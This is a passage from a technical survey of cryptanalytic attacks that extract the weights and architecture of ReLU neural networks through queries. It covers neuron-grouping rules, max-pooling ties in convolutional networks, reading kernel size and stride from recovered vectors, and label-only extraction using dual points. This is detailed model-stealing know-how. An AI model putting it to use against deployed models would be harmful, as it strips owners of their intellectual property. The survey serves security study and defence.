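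The existing attack measures the signatures correctly but groups them wrongly. To compare two signatures, it divides each by one of its own entries and counts how many of the resulting entries agree. With 784 inputs, ten agreeing entries are enough for a match, no matter how much the other 774 differ. The attack then groups all signatures connected by a chain of matches, so one false match can merge two groups.

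For example, with six inputs the rule requires four agreeing entries. The signatures $(1,2,3,4,5,6)$ and $(1,2,3,4,7,2)$ agree in the first four, so the rule assigns them to the same neuron, although they point in clearly different directions.

Wu and colleagues replace the rule with one they call SimBreak. For two signatures $p$ and $q$, it finds the factor $\lambda^*$ that brings $\lambda^* q$ as close as possible to $p$ over all the entries the two have in common. It then measures what is left:

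$$D=\frac{\lVert p-\lambda^* q\rVert}{\lVert p\rVert}=\sqrt{1-\cos^2\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. In the six-input example, $D$ is 0.46, whereas two measurements of the same neuron would give nearly zero. SimBreak also requires the biases to agree after scaling by the same factor, which separates neurons whose hyperplanes are parallel.

| Protected network | False matches under the old rule | Largest relative error with SimBreak | Critical points used |
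|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8-8-1 | 83 | $2^{-24.04}$ | 27 |
| 784-16-16-1 | 337 | $2^{-23.81}$ | 52 |
| 784-32-32-1 | 12,338 | $2^{-23.66}$ | 97 |
| 784-64-64-1 | 50,074 | $2^{-22.27}$ | 200 |

The old rule put every first-layer neuron in these four networks in a wrong group, and the attack recovered no signatures. With SimBreak, the attack recovered all of them, as it did in two deeper networks with layers of 16 neurons. The old rule produced no false matches in unprotected networks of the same four shapes.

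The new rule also corrects the count for an attacker who doesn't know the layer's width, although Wu and colleagues tested only an attacker who knows the architecture. Under the old rule, counting groups in a protected layer would have given far too small a width, and an attacker who didn't know the architecture would have had no known width to compare it with.

A stronger penalty probably wouldn't make the defence work. To defeat SimBreak, two neurons would have to match in both weights and bias to within the attacker's measurement error, which is around one part in five million here. The attacker could then treat them as a single neuron with combined outgoing weights and lose almost nothing. Wu and colleagues make this point for exactly identical neurons.

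Similarity between neurons may be a bigger problem in the next step, sign recovery, because similar neurons are what cause the wiggle method to return wrong signs. Wu and colleagues didn't test this step. In a first layer with 784 inputs and at most 64 neurons, the attacker can avoid the wiggle method by changing one neuron's value at a time, though this takes a larger step the more alike two neurons are. Deeper layers often don't allow this, so similar neurons there could leave the attacker with correct signatures but wrong signs.

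## Architecture recovery in convolutional networks

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture of a fully connected network has to find only the number of layers and their widths. A convolutional network has several more settings in each layer. In September 2026, Liu, Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker can find these settings from weight vectors that existing attacks compute, because the settings determine which entries of those vectors are zero.

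### Convolution as a sparse matrix

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies every kernel weight by the input value beneath it, sums the products and adds a bias. This sum is the response at that position, and a ReLU follows. Every position uses the same kernel and the same bias. Besides the kernel's size, the layer has these settings:

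- The stride is the distance the kernel moves between one position and the next.
- Padding is a border of zeros around the input. "Valid" padding means no border, and "same" padding means a border just wide enough to keep the output the same size as the input at stride 1.
- Channels are parallel grids of values, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. A layer has one kernel for each output channel, and each kernel has a separate slice for each input channel.
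- Pooling shrinks each output channel by replacing every small window of responses with their average or their maximum. The window has its own size and stride.

For an input of height $h$, kernel height $k$, padding $p$ on each side and stride $s$, the output has height $\lfloor (h+2p-k)/s\rfloor+1$.

The one-dimensional case shows how this becomes a matrix. With an input of five numbers, a kernel $(a,b,c)$, stride 1 and no padding, the layer multiplies its input by

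$$\begin{pmatrix} a&b&c&0&0\\ 0&a&b&c&0\\ 0&0&a&b&c \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row holds the weights of one neuron, which applies the kernel at one position, so the rows are shifted copies of each other. A stride of 2 removes the middle row. Padding the input with one zero at each end adds the rows $(b,c,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,a,b)$, where part of the kernel extends past the edge of the input. For an image, each row is zero outside one square patch.

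Several of the attacks target a modern version of LeNet-5. Its first layer applies six $5\times5$ kernels to a $32\times32$ image, which gives 4,704 responses. The matrix for this layer has about 4.8 million entries, but only 117,600 are non-zero, and these are copies of 150 weights.

Such a matrix violates two conditions from the theory of fully connected networks. Daniely and Granot's theorem requires every first-layer weight to be non-zero, and the simplest sign test requires linearly independent rows, but 4,704 rows of length 1,024 can't be independent. Neither violation is a serious obstacle. A random line still crosses every neuron's hyperplane. Because the neurons in a channel share a kernel, the layer has six unknown signs instead of 4,704, so even an exhaustive search would cover only 64 combinations.

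### Max pooling hides some kinks and adds others

Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that their attack "can be applied without modifications to convolutional networks", since a convolution is a special kind of fully connected layer. This is reasonable for networks without pooling. It also holds for average pooling, which is linear and so only changes the matrix between two ReLU layers. But Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* that max pooling interferes with the attack in two ways.

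The first problem is that max pooling hides many ReLU kinks. Suppose the four responses in a $2\times2$ window are $0$, $-2$, $-1$ and $-1$. The first neuron is at its kink, which is visible because the window's output starts to rise as soon as that neuron's response becomes positive. If one of the other responses were $2$, the window would output $2$ on both sides of the kink, and the kink would not appear in the network's output. If the responses were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, only one kink in eight would be visible.

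The second problem is a new kind of kink, which occurs where two positive responses tie for the maximum. Crossing the tie changes which response is larger, so the slope of the output jumps although no ReLU has switched. The 2020 attack would treat this as an ordinary neuron's kink and recover the wrong weights, because the second difference at a tie measures the difference between two neurons' weight vectors.

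Ties are also far more common than visible ReLU kinks. Out of 10,000 critical points in a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, Chen and colleagues counted 6,487 ties and 1,400 ReLU kinks from the first layer, and 1,548 ties and 15 ReLU kinks from the second.

A weaker version of the 2024 statement still holds. A network with max pooling is equivalent to some fully connected ReLU network, because $\max(p,q)=q+\sigma(p-q)$ and a tie is therefore the kink of an additional ReLU neuron. Rewriting a $2\times2$ window this way takes two more hidden layers, one to compare the responses in pairs and one to compare the winners. LeNet-5 would grow from four hidden layers to eight, and the fully connected attacks have trouble with depth. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, also treat max pooling as an extension of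 ReLU, but they report that using the convolutional structure directly needs much less computation than reducing the network to a large, sparse, fully connected one.

### What an attacker learns from a tie

Chen and colleagues give an example with a $5\times5$ input and a kernel whose rows are $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$. Two neighbouring patches of the input are

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&7\\-3&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}7&-1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

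With zero bias, both give a response of 19, which is the largest in their pooling window. Second differences at this input give the attacker the difference between the two neurons' weight vectors, up to a factor. It is zero except in the block

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\3&1&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block is one column wider than the kernel because the patches are one column apart. Its first column is the kernel's first column, and its last column is the kernel's second column with the sign reversed.

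The attacker could read the kernel from the block, but there is a more precise method. Once the attacker knows which two patches tied, the equality of their responses is an equation in the kernel weights alone:

$$-c_{11}+8c_{12}-5c_{21}+0\,c_{22}=0.$$

The true kernel satisfies this equation, since $-1+16-15=0$. Three independent equations of this kind would determine the four weights up to a common factor, and Chen and colleagues collect slightly more ties than there are weights. For a $5\times5$ kernel on a $32\times32$ image, the system has 25 unknowns, while solving for a whole row of the matrix involves 1,024, most of whose true values are zero. Having fewer unknowns reduces the effect of rounding error on the recovered weights.

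The attacker can also easily determine the kernel's sign. If the sign is wrong, the tied responses are the smallest in their window instead of the largest.

A tie doesn't reveal the bias, because both responses contain the same bias and it cancels, so the attacker needs at least one visible ReLU kink per channel. Sometimes a channel has none, because its neurons share a kernel and a bias, and if one is always active, the others probably are too. In that case, Chen and colleagues use the recovered kernel to look for inputs where one response is close to zero and the other responses in its window are well below zero. If that fails, they suggest recovering the bias from deeper layers.

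### Attacks that start from a known architecture

Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote convolutions as sparse matrices and extended the fully connected attack to networks with average pooling, using only labels. They regarded max pooling as an open challenge because it discards every value in a window except the largest. Chen and colleagues and Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues both solved this problem within the year for attackers who see numerical outputs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), the same group that developed the algebraic attack, presented the first attack on max pooling from labels in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. They grouped critical points by kernel instead of by neuron, so points from different positions could contribute to the same solution. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026)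 presented another attack from labels in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

| Attack on LeNet-5 | Pooling | Attacker sees | Convolutional layers covered | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Average | Labels | Second only | $2^{32.34}$ | 190.84 |
| Chen and colleagues | Max | Numerical outputs | Both | $2^{27.29}$ | 42.11 |
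| Chen and colleagues | Max | Labels | Both | $2^{30.96}$ | 12.65 |

The times come from separate experiments, so the query counts are the safer comparison. Of the two max-pooling attacks, the one that used labels needed about 13 times as many queries.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues tested their attack on a small network in the style of VGG, a family of image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. They work out which layer a critical point belongs to by using each neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. In LeNet-5, a first-layer neuron's receptive field is $5\times5$ pixels and a second-layer neuron's is $14\times14$. A tie in the first layer involves at most $6\times6$ pixels, so any kink that involves a larger area must come from a deeper layer.

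Chen and colleagues' attack on numerical outputs requires the attacker to know the kernel sizes, pooling window sizes and strides. It recovered every parameter of a reduced LeNet-5, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer of 20 neurons, with a maximum error of $2^{-27.14}$. On the standard LeNet-5, it recovered both convolutional layers and 93.33% of the weights in the first fully connected layer, or 112 of its 120 neurons. The other eight neurons were always active or always inactive on the inputs searched, so an attacker who had to infer the layer's width by counting neurons would have got it wrong.

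Other settings make less difference to this attack. A larger convolution stride leaves fewer critical points but doesn't change what each one reveals. "Same" padding produces neurons with cut-off kernels at the border, which the attack filters out. If pooling windows overlap, one neuron can tie in two windows at once. The attack discards the points where this happens because they mix two differences. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, is active only during training, so it doesn't affect the attack.

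Chen and colleagues also outlined a potential attack for when the kernel size is the one missing setting. The runs of non-zero entries in a recovered vector limit the possible sizes, and the attacker can try each remaining size on several critical points until only one fits all of them. This takes no further queries. Liu, Ma and colleagues developed the same basic idea into a method for recovering all the settings.

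### Reading the layer type, kernel size and stride

Liu, Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only the network's input and output dimensions. In practice, the attacker must also know how the input values are arranged as an image, because the method treats each value's position as a row and a column. The method also requires arbitrary inputs, ReLU activations and 64-bit arithmetic.

As in the earlier attacks, the attacker works through the layers in order. At each critical point, they solve for a weight vector in terms of the current layer's inputs. The set of positions where this vector is non-zero is its support, and its shape depends on where the kink comes from:

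| Source of the kink | Support |
|---|---|
| ReLU in the current convolutional layer | One $k\times k$ patch |
| Tie in the current convolutional layer | Two $k\times k$ patches, possibly overlapping |
| ReLU or tie in a deeper convolutional layer | A union of patches, usually several |
| Fully connected neuron | The whole input |

To identify the layer type, the attacker draws the smallest rectangle around each support and classifies the layer as convolutional if any rectangle is smaller than the whole input. A layer whose kernel is as large as its input is therefore classified as fully connected, which is correct. Pruning could cause an error, however. If the owner has removed all of a fully connected neuron's weights along one edge of the image, that neuron's rectangle is smaller than the input, and the attacker wrongly classifies the layer as convolutional.

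Suppose now that a layer has a $17\times17$ input, one channel, a $3\times3$ kernel, stride 2 and no padding, followed by $2\times2$ max pooling with stride 2. The attacker knows only the input size and has found these four supports:

| Point | Rows | Columns | Shape of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5–7 | 9–11 | Full $3\times3$ square |
| B | 7–9 | 5–7 | Full $3\times3$ square |
| C | 5–7 | 5–9 | Full $3\times5$ rectangle |
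| D | 9–13 | 9–13 | Two $3\times3$ squares that share one corner position |

A and B are single patches, so the kernel is $3\times3$. C is a tie between horizontal neighbours, and the shorter side of its bounding rectangle is also 3. D is a tie between diagonal neighbours. Its bounding rectangle is $5\times5$, which would give the wrong kernel size, but the non-zero entries along each edge form a run of three. All four points therefore give a kernel size of 3. When points give different sizes, as can happen if the sample includes points from deeper layers, the method takes a vote.

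To find the stride, the attacker compares the top-left corners of the supports, which are at $(5,9)$, $(7,5)$, $(5,5)$ and $(9,9)$. Differences between their rows or columns must be multiples of the stride. The smallest non-zero difference is 2, between rows 5 and 7, so the stride is 2.

Without point B, the smallest difference would be 4 and the attacker would get the stride wrong. The attacker could detect the mistake from point C, which is two columns wider than the kernel, so its two patches must start two columns apart. In general, the attacker needs enough points to include two neighbouring positions.

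Points from deeper layers can have supports that look like those in the table. To remove these points, Liu, Ma and colleagues also compare the vectors' entries. All ReLU kinks from one kernel give proportional vectors. For ties, the ratio of the first non-zero entry to the last depends only on the kernel. In the example with the $2\times2$ kernel, this ratio is $1$ to $-4$, whichever two patches tie. Points from deeper layers rarely repeat such a ratio.

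### Padding, channels and pooling

The supports in the example all lie too far from the edges of the image for padding to affect them, so the attacker looks at the edges to identify the padding. If a $3\times3$ kernel hangs one column over the left edge, its first column falls on zeros the attacker can't change. The support is then only two columns wide, matching the kernel's middle and last columns. Finding even one such cut-off patch shows that the layer uses "same" padding.

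If the attacker finds no cut-off patch, the method concludes that the padding is "valid". This is weaker evidence, since the search might have missed one.

To count the output channels, the attacker uses the same ratios to group the points by kernel, then counts the groups. This is much easier than counting neurons in a fully connected layer, because a critical point at any position in a channel identifies its kernel. If each of the six channels in LeNet-5's first layer were equally likely to supply the next point, the attacker would need about 24 points on average to see every channel twice, compared with 434 to see each of 64 separate neurons twice. The attacker would still miss a channel that is inactive on every input they try.

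Ties also show that the network uses max pooling, because only max pooling produces them. The largest distance between two tied patches gives the size of the pooling window. In the example this distance is two columns, or one convolution stride, so the window is two responses wide. To find the pooling stride, the attacker compares the positions of ties with this largest distance. C starts at column 5 and D at column 9, which is two convolution strides later, so the pooling window moves two responses at a time.

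If there are no ties, the layer has either average pooling or none, and the attacker finds out which from the next layer. They first recover that layer's vectors as if there were no pooling. With average pooling, each weight of the next layer is then spread evenly over a window. In one dimension, if the pooling averages pairs and the next layer has weights $(3,-1,2)$, the attacker sees

$$(1.5,\;1.5,\;-0.5,\;-0.5,\;1,\;1).$$

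The length of the repeated runs equals the window size. Zeros between the runs mean the pooling stride is larger than the window, and sums of neighbouring values mean the windows overlap. Without pooling, there are no repeated runs.

### Results and limits

Liu, Ma and colleagues combined this method with the two attacks by Chen and colleagues, one for numerical outputs and one for labels. They tested the combination on two of the networks from those attacks, including the LeNet-5 variant. Both networks have two convolutional layers with $5\times5$ kernels, stride 1, "valid" padding and $2\times2$ max pooling, and differ only in their numbers of channels. The method recovered every layer's settings exactly from either kind of output, and the weights recovered afterward were as accurate as in the original attacks.

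For the smaller network, with numerical outputs, the complete attack used $2^{20.48}$ queries (about 1.5 million) and took 159 seconds. Architecture recovery used $2^{17.71}$ of those queries (about 15%) and took 17 of the 159 seconds. Parameter recovery needs the same critical points, so the attack would need these queries even if the architecture were already known.

But the 15% share depends heavily on how many queries the rest of the attack uses. Chen and colleagues, who knew the architecture, recovered the convolutional layers of a network with this design using only $2^{15.06}$ queries, about 34,000. The architecture phase alone used six times as many, although the two totals may not cover the same layers.

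Two networks with nearly identical settings are a narrow test, so Liu, Ma and colleagues also built one in which the settings vary:

| Convolutional layer | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Output channels | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3\times3$ | 1 | Same | 1 | None |
| 2 | $5\times5$ | 1 | Same | 2 | Average, $2\times2$, stride 2 |
| 3 | $3\times3$ | 2 | Valid | 3 | Max, $3\times3$, stride 2 |

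With 700 critical points per layer, they again recovered every setting. This is good evidence that the rules work in combination, but the network has only 813 parameters, including its fully connected layers, and classifies 89.3% of test digits correctly. No network in these architecture-recovery experiments has more than three convolutional layers, and the largest such layer has 16 output channels. The attacker infers each layer's settings from vectors that depend on all previously recovered layers, so in a much deeper network the attacker would have to tell small weights from zeros despite accumulated rounding errors. All the experiments use 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps those errors small.

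The method also assumes that all the convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones and that each layer receives only the output of the one before it. The rules for individual layers cover undilated square kernels, square pooling windows and the two standard kinds of padding.

This order excludes several well-known designs. ResNet has skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. An attacker who recovered the layers in between but didn't know about the connection would calculate the wrong inputs for everything after it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had also excluded skip connections in 2024. In DenseNet, a layer receives the outputs of several earlier layers, and GoogLeNet runs kernels of different sizes in parallel.

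## How label-only outputs change the structural conditions

A model's owner can withhold the numerical outputs and return only the winning class. The attacker then can't measure slopes, and most kinks can't be detected because the label is the same on both sides of them. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the largest output. Within each linear region of the network, the two classes tie where a linear equation holds, so the boundary is flat. It bends where it crosses into another region, because a hidden neuron switches on or off there. Labels can therefore reveal a neuron only if it switches somewhere on the decision boundary.

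### From a bend to a signature

A dual point is an input that lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's critical set. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* describes how to find one. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the interval between them to locate a point on the boundary. The attacker then finds a second boundary point nearby and follows the straight line through both points until the boundary bends away from the line.

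The attacker then measures the boundary's normal vector (the direction perpendicular to the boundary) on each side of the bend. From a point just off the boundary, they search along each input coordinate for the distance at which the label changes. These distances are inversely proportional to the normal's entries. Each entry takes a binary search, so with 3,072 inputs and 50 halvings per search, one normal takes about 150,000 queries.

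An attacker learns less from a bend in the decision boundary than from a kink in the numerical output. Suppose the difference between the two tied outputs has slope $g$ where the neuron is inactive and $g+cw$ where it is active. An attacker who knew both slopes could subtract them to get the weight vector $w$ up to a factor. With only labels, the attacker can find the directions of the slopes, which are normal to the boundary on either side of the bend, but not their lengths. The attacker therefore learns only that $w$ is some combination of the two normals.

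A second bend from the same neuron removes this uncertainty. Take a network with four inputs and a first-layer neuron with weights $(1,1,2,3)$, and suppose the attacker measures these normals, each up to scale:

| Dual point | Normal on one side | Normal on the other side | Form of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $(1,0,0,0)$ | $(2,1,2,3)$ | $(?,1,2,3)$ |
| Second | $(0,1,0,0)$ | $(1,2,2,3)$ | $(1,?,2,3)$ |

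Only $(1,1,2,3)$ fits both rows. If the two dual points belonged to different neurons, generally no vector would fit both, so the attacker can use the same comparison to find which dual points belong to the same neuron. For later layers, the attacker uses the recovered layers to translate the measurements into the previous layer's outputs. Inactive neurons leave gaps in the signature, as they do with raw outputs, and the attacker needs more dual points to fill them.

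### What the boundary can hide

The two-input network from the explanation of Daniely and Granot's algorithm shows how much labels can hide. Its first layer outputs $y_1=\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$ and $y_2=\sigma(x_1-x_2+2)$, and the network computes

$$M=\sigma(y_1+2y_2-9)-\sigma(21-2y_1-y_2).$$

If the attacker learns only whether $M$ is positive, they can find a boundary with three straight parts:

| Part of the boundary | Equation | Active first-layer neurons |
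|---|---|---|
| Between $(4.5,-3.5)$ and $(4.5,6.5)$ | $x_1=4.5$ | Both |
| Above $(4.5,6.5)$ | $x_1+x_2=11$ | First |
| Below $(4.5,-3.5)$ | $x_1-x_2=8$ | Second |

Each bend in the boundary comes from a first-layer neuron. Both second-layer neurons are active along the whole boundary, so neither bends it, although an attacker who can read $M$ itself can see kinks from both.

$M$ is positive exactly when $y_1+y_2>10$. A network with one hidden layer and the output $y_1+y_2-10$ therefore gives the same label as $M$ on every input, so no attack that uses only labels can detect or recover the second layer of $M$. Even an attacker who knows that $M$ has two hidden layers would never find the second one.

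### One active neuron at a time

On the part of the boundary where $x_1+x_2=11$, only the first neuron is active, so the boundary's normal, $(1,1)$, is that neuron's signature. Chen, Dong and colleagues used this principle to build the first attack that recovers parameters from labels, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). For every hidden neuron, the attack requires a boundary point where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the previous layer is active.

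Labels don't show which neurons are active at a point. The attacker therefore collects many boundary points, tries every way of assigning them to neurons and keeps the reconstruction that best matches the labels. With $n$ hidden neurons in $k$ hidden layers, the computation grows as $n\,2^{n^2+n+k}$, or about $2^{114}$ for ten neurons in one layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* says this attack needs a polynomial number of queries, but the analysis by Chen and colleagues gives a number proportional to $d_0\,2^n$, because the attacker needs about $2^n$ boundary points to find the rare activation patterns.

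The attack requires a known architecture, a single output and an input at least as wide as each hidden layer. The equations imply a stricter condition, that the network is contractive up to its last hidden layer, meaning no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it. This is because the attacker solves for each layer through the product of all the earlier weight matrices, and the rank of that product can't exceed the width of the narrowest earlier layer.

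The activity condition is even more restrictive. With one hidden layer, the output at the required point is $v_jz_j+c$. Since $z_j$ is positive, the output can be zero only if $v_j$ and $c$ have opposite signs, so every outgoing weight must have the opposite sign to the output constant. If the signs are random, the probability of this is $2^{-d_1}$, or one in 16 for four neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some networks lack the patterns they need.

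The experiments used networks with at most four hidden neurons. The attack recovered all 100,489 parameters of a 25120-4-1 network, almost all of them input weights, with a maximum error of $2^{-23.19}$ from about 107 million queries.

### The polynomial-time attack

The attack based on dual points avoids the exponential search and works with any number of classes. It still assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and their widths, but it doesn't require a contractive network. Each dual point may give too few equations to determine a signature, but combining dual points from different regions can give enough, even in a layer wider than the input.

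A narrow earlier layer can still interfere with sorting the dual points by neuron. Let $\nu$ be the number of previous-layer neurons active at one or both of two dual points. If the points belong to the same neuron, their measurements span fewer than $\nu$ dimensions, so the attacker tests for this. But if the earlier layers pass on only $r$ independent directions at each point, the measurements can span at most $2r$ dimensions. With $r=30$ and $\nu=80$, that is at most 60, so every pair would pass the test, even pairs from different neurons.

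To find a neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a dual point and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the neuron's active side, its output also changes, so later neurons tend to change faster and switch sooner. The side with the shorter distance is usually the active one, and the attacker takes a majority vote over many dual points.

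No hidden neurons follow the last hidden layer, so the attacker measures the distance to another class's boundary instead. A two-class network has no other class boundary, but copying the function doesn't require the signs of this layer's neurons, just as with raw outputs.

The test network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters. It had 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth of 64, and ten outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* reports recovering the signatures of its 832 hidden neurons, usually to 18 or more bits, and all of their signs.

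The experiment was a proof of concept that used information a real attacker wouldn't have. It calculated the boundary's normals from the network's internal gradients and assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers. It also skipped the computation needed to sort the dual points by neuron, which would have taken weeks for a million points. The sign test was given its dual points and normals. The result is good evidence that each step works on a trained network of this size, but it isn't a complete black-box extraction.

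In the experiment, some neurons were almost never active, and finding all the weights in the deeper layers could take millions of dual points. A later objection concerned this difficulty.

### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial bound assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this assumption becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. They trained 20-layer networks (including the output layer), with 256 neurons per hidden layer, on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. Using random inputs from a normal distribution, they measured how often the least active neuron in each layer was active and how often the most active neuron was inactive. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth.

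They also collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. A neuron's share was proportional to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the neuron is active. This is the chance that two random inputs put it in different states. The chance is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and 0.000002 for one that is inactive on one input in a million, so the attacker would need about 250,000 times as many dual points to find the second neuron as to find the first.

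Ito and colleagues call a neuron dead if it is practically always inactive and persistent if it is practically always active. Missing a dead neuron does no harm, but missing a persistent neuron is worse than missing an ordinary one. The next layer's signatures are correct only at points where the missed neuron is inactive, and a persistent neuron has practically no such points.

Ito and colleagues calculate the resulting error. The attacker estimates a next-layer signature from a matrix $\tilde G$, which holds the average products of the known neurons' changes along the dual points' flat sets. The signature should be the vector that the matrix turns into zero. But the vector of true weights on the known neurons is turned into zero by a different matrix $G$, where

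$$\tilde G=G+\frac{\beta\beta^{\mathsf T}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average squared change of the missed neuron, and $\beta$ contains the average products of its changes with those of the known neurons. The attacker can't compute $G$ without knowing the missed neuron. The extra term does no harm if $\beta$ is exactly perpendicular or parallel to the true vector, but there is no reason to expect either in a trained network.

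The error from missing a persistent neuron was measured by leaving one out in the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. More dual points reduced the error only up to a limit. The remaining error, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated signatures, was smaller in wider networks. Doubling the width cut it by a little more than half on digits and by about two thirds on Fashion-MNIST, but an attacker can't change the width of the target network.

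Ito and colleagues observed the exponential scaling empirically and did not prove that it holds for all trained networks. They drew inputs from one distribution, and a better search might find some of the missing switches. Their result still undermines the claim of polynomial time for deep networks in general, because that claim depended on an assumption about how often neurons switch.

### Recovering persistent neurons from the next layer

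Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy, cross-layer extraction, which relies on the fact that a persistent neuron only passes on an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Let $P$ be the set of persistent neurons in a layer, $y_j$ the outputs of the other neurons and $h$ the output of the layer before. The pre-activation of neuron $k$ in the next layer is

$$\sum_{j\notin P}V_{kj}\,y_j+\Bigl(\sum_{j\in P}V_{kj}\,w_j\Bigr)\cdot h+\text{constant}.$$

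The attacker uses neuron $k$'s dual points to solve for its weights on both layers at once. In the two-input network, one second-layer neuron has the pre-activation $y_1+2y_2-9$. If the second first-layer neuron were persistent, this would equal $y_1+2x_1-2x_2-5$. The attacker would recover the coefficients $(1,2,-2)$, the last two of which are a multiple of the persistent neuron's weight vector, $(1,-1)$. The attacker can't separate the persistent neuron's sign and bias from the next layer's weights and bias, but the copy works without them because it leaves out that neuron's ReLU.

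If a layer has several persistent neurons, each next-layer neuron gives only a mixture of their weight vectors. By collecting at least as many mixtures as there are persistent neurons, the attacker learns the space those vectors span and can use any basis for it. The number of independent mixtures also shows how many persistent neurons the layer has. The dual points must include both states of every other neuron in the layer, because a neuron that is active at every dual point gets mixed in with the persistent ones.

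The matching test also needs more data, because $y$ and $h$ are closely related and any two dual points appear to match. In digit classifiers, three dual points were enough to tell correct groups from incorrect ones when layers had 128 or 256 neurons, and four were enough when they had 64. The fourth layers of these networks had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons at widths of 64, 128 and 256, respectively. Cross-layer extraction found the correct number each time, and the recovered space differed from the true one by an angle of about $10^{-8}$.

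The copy is correct as long as the persistent neurons stay active and the dead ones stay inactive. If there are 13 of these neurons in total and each leaves its usual state on at most one input in a million, the copy can be wrong on at most 13 inputs in a million. The method assumes noise-free dual points, as does the attack it repairs.

### The attacks of August and September 2026

The algebraic attack by Chen and colleagues uses two tests to sort dual points faster. The first checks whether the four normals at a pair of dual points span only three dimensions, as they do in the four-input example if the two pairs have the same common vector. The second estimates a signature from each dual point alone and compares the directions of the estimates, which works best in wide layers. For 2,000 dual points, the second test took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original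 method.

On a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues recovered all the signatures in the first two layers and 26 in the third, using only labels. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. They also tried the 832-neuron network, using internal gradients to find 100,000 dual points. These were enough for the whole first layer but for only 238 of the 256 neurons in the second.

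In September, Ito and colleagues published a complete attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker measures the angle between each of the two normals at a dual point and the direction in which the neuron's pre-activation rises fastest. The neuron contributes to the normal only on its active side, so over many dual points the angle varies more on that side. The test reuses the dual points from signature recovery, so it needs no new queries or walking along the boundary. With 50 dual points per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

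The complete attack also has to reject false signatures. Some arise when neurons in earlier layers are nearly always in the same state, which lets dual points from different neurons pass the matching test. Others arise only with label-only outputs, when two dual points border the same flat piece of the decision boundary and so share its normal, which the attacker can mistake for a signature.

Ito and colleagues used cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights and recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on digits or Fashion-MNIST. Only dead or almost dead neurons were not recovered. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. This is the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone, though the layers are much narrower than those in the 832-neuron experiment.

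A later version of the polynomial-time paper added a complete black-box demonstration. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* notes that the demonstration targeted an artificial network whose weights didn't come from training, so it doesn't answer the objection about neurons that rarely switch in trained networks.

### Which conditions are stricter

| Condition | With raw outputs | With labels |
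|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU network | Assumed by the basic attacks | The same |
| Known depth and widths | Usually assumed, but recoverable under some conditions | Assumed, and sometimes impossible to recover |
| Contractive layers | Not required by the later attacks | Not required by the polynomial-time attack |
| Where a neuron must switch | Anywhere the output responds | On the decision boundary |
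| Persistent neurons | Cause errors in later layers | The same, and harder to avoid |

The main change is that neurons must switch on the decision boundary. Daniely and Granot's second-layer dimension condition makes it likely that the output responds to every first-layer neuron everywhere, but it doesn't ensure that a neuron's hyperplane meets the decision boundary. More classes help the attacker because they add boundaries that each neuron could bend. Ten classes can have up to 45 pairwise boundaries.

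Ito and colleagues expect persistent neurons to cause the same errors in attacks that use raw outputs as in those that use only labels, because the attacker still has to remove each recovered layer before attacking the next. They believe a version of cross-layer extraction would help with raw outputs too, but leave its development open.

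## How far deployed models meet the assumptions

Researchers trained most of the networks in these attacks specifically for the experiments. These networks compute in 64-bit arithmetic, accept any real numbers as inputs and are mostly small. Deployed models usually differ in several of these respects, and large language models differ in all of them. Some small deployed classifiers do have the structure the attacks assume. Their main protections are low-precision arithmetic and the limits of the interface.

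### Which architectures are public

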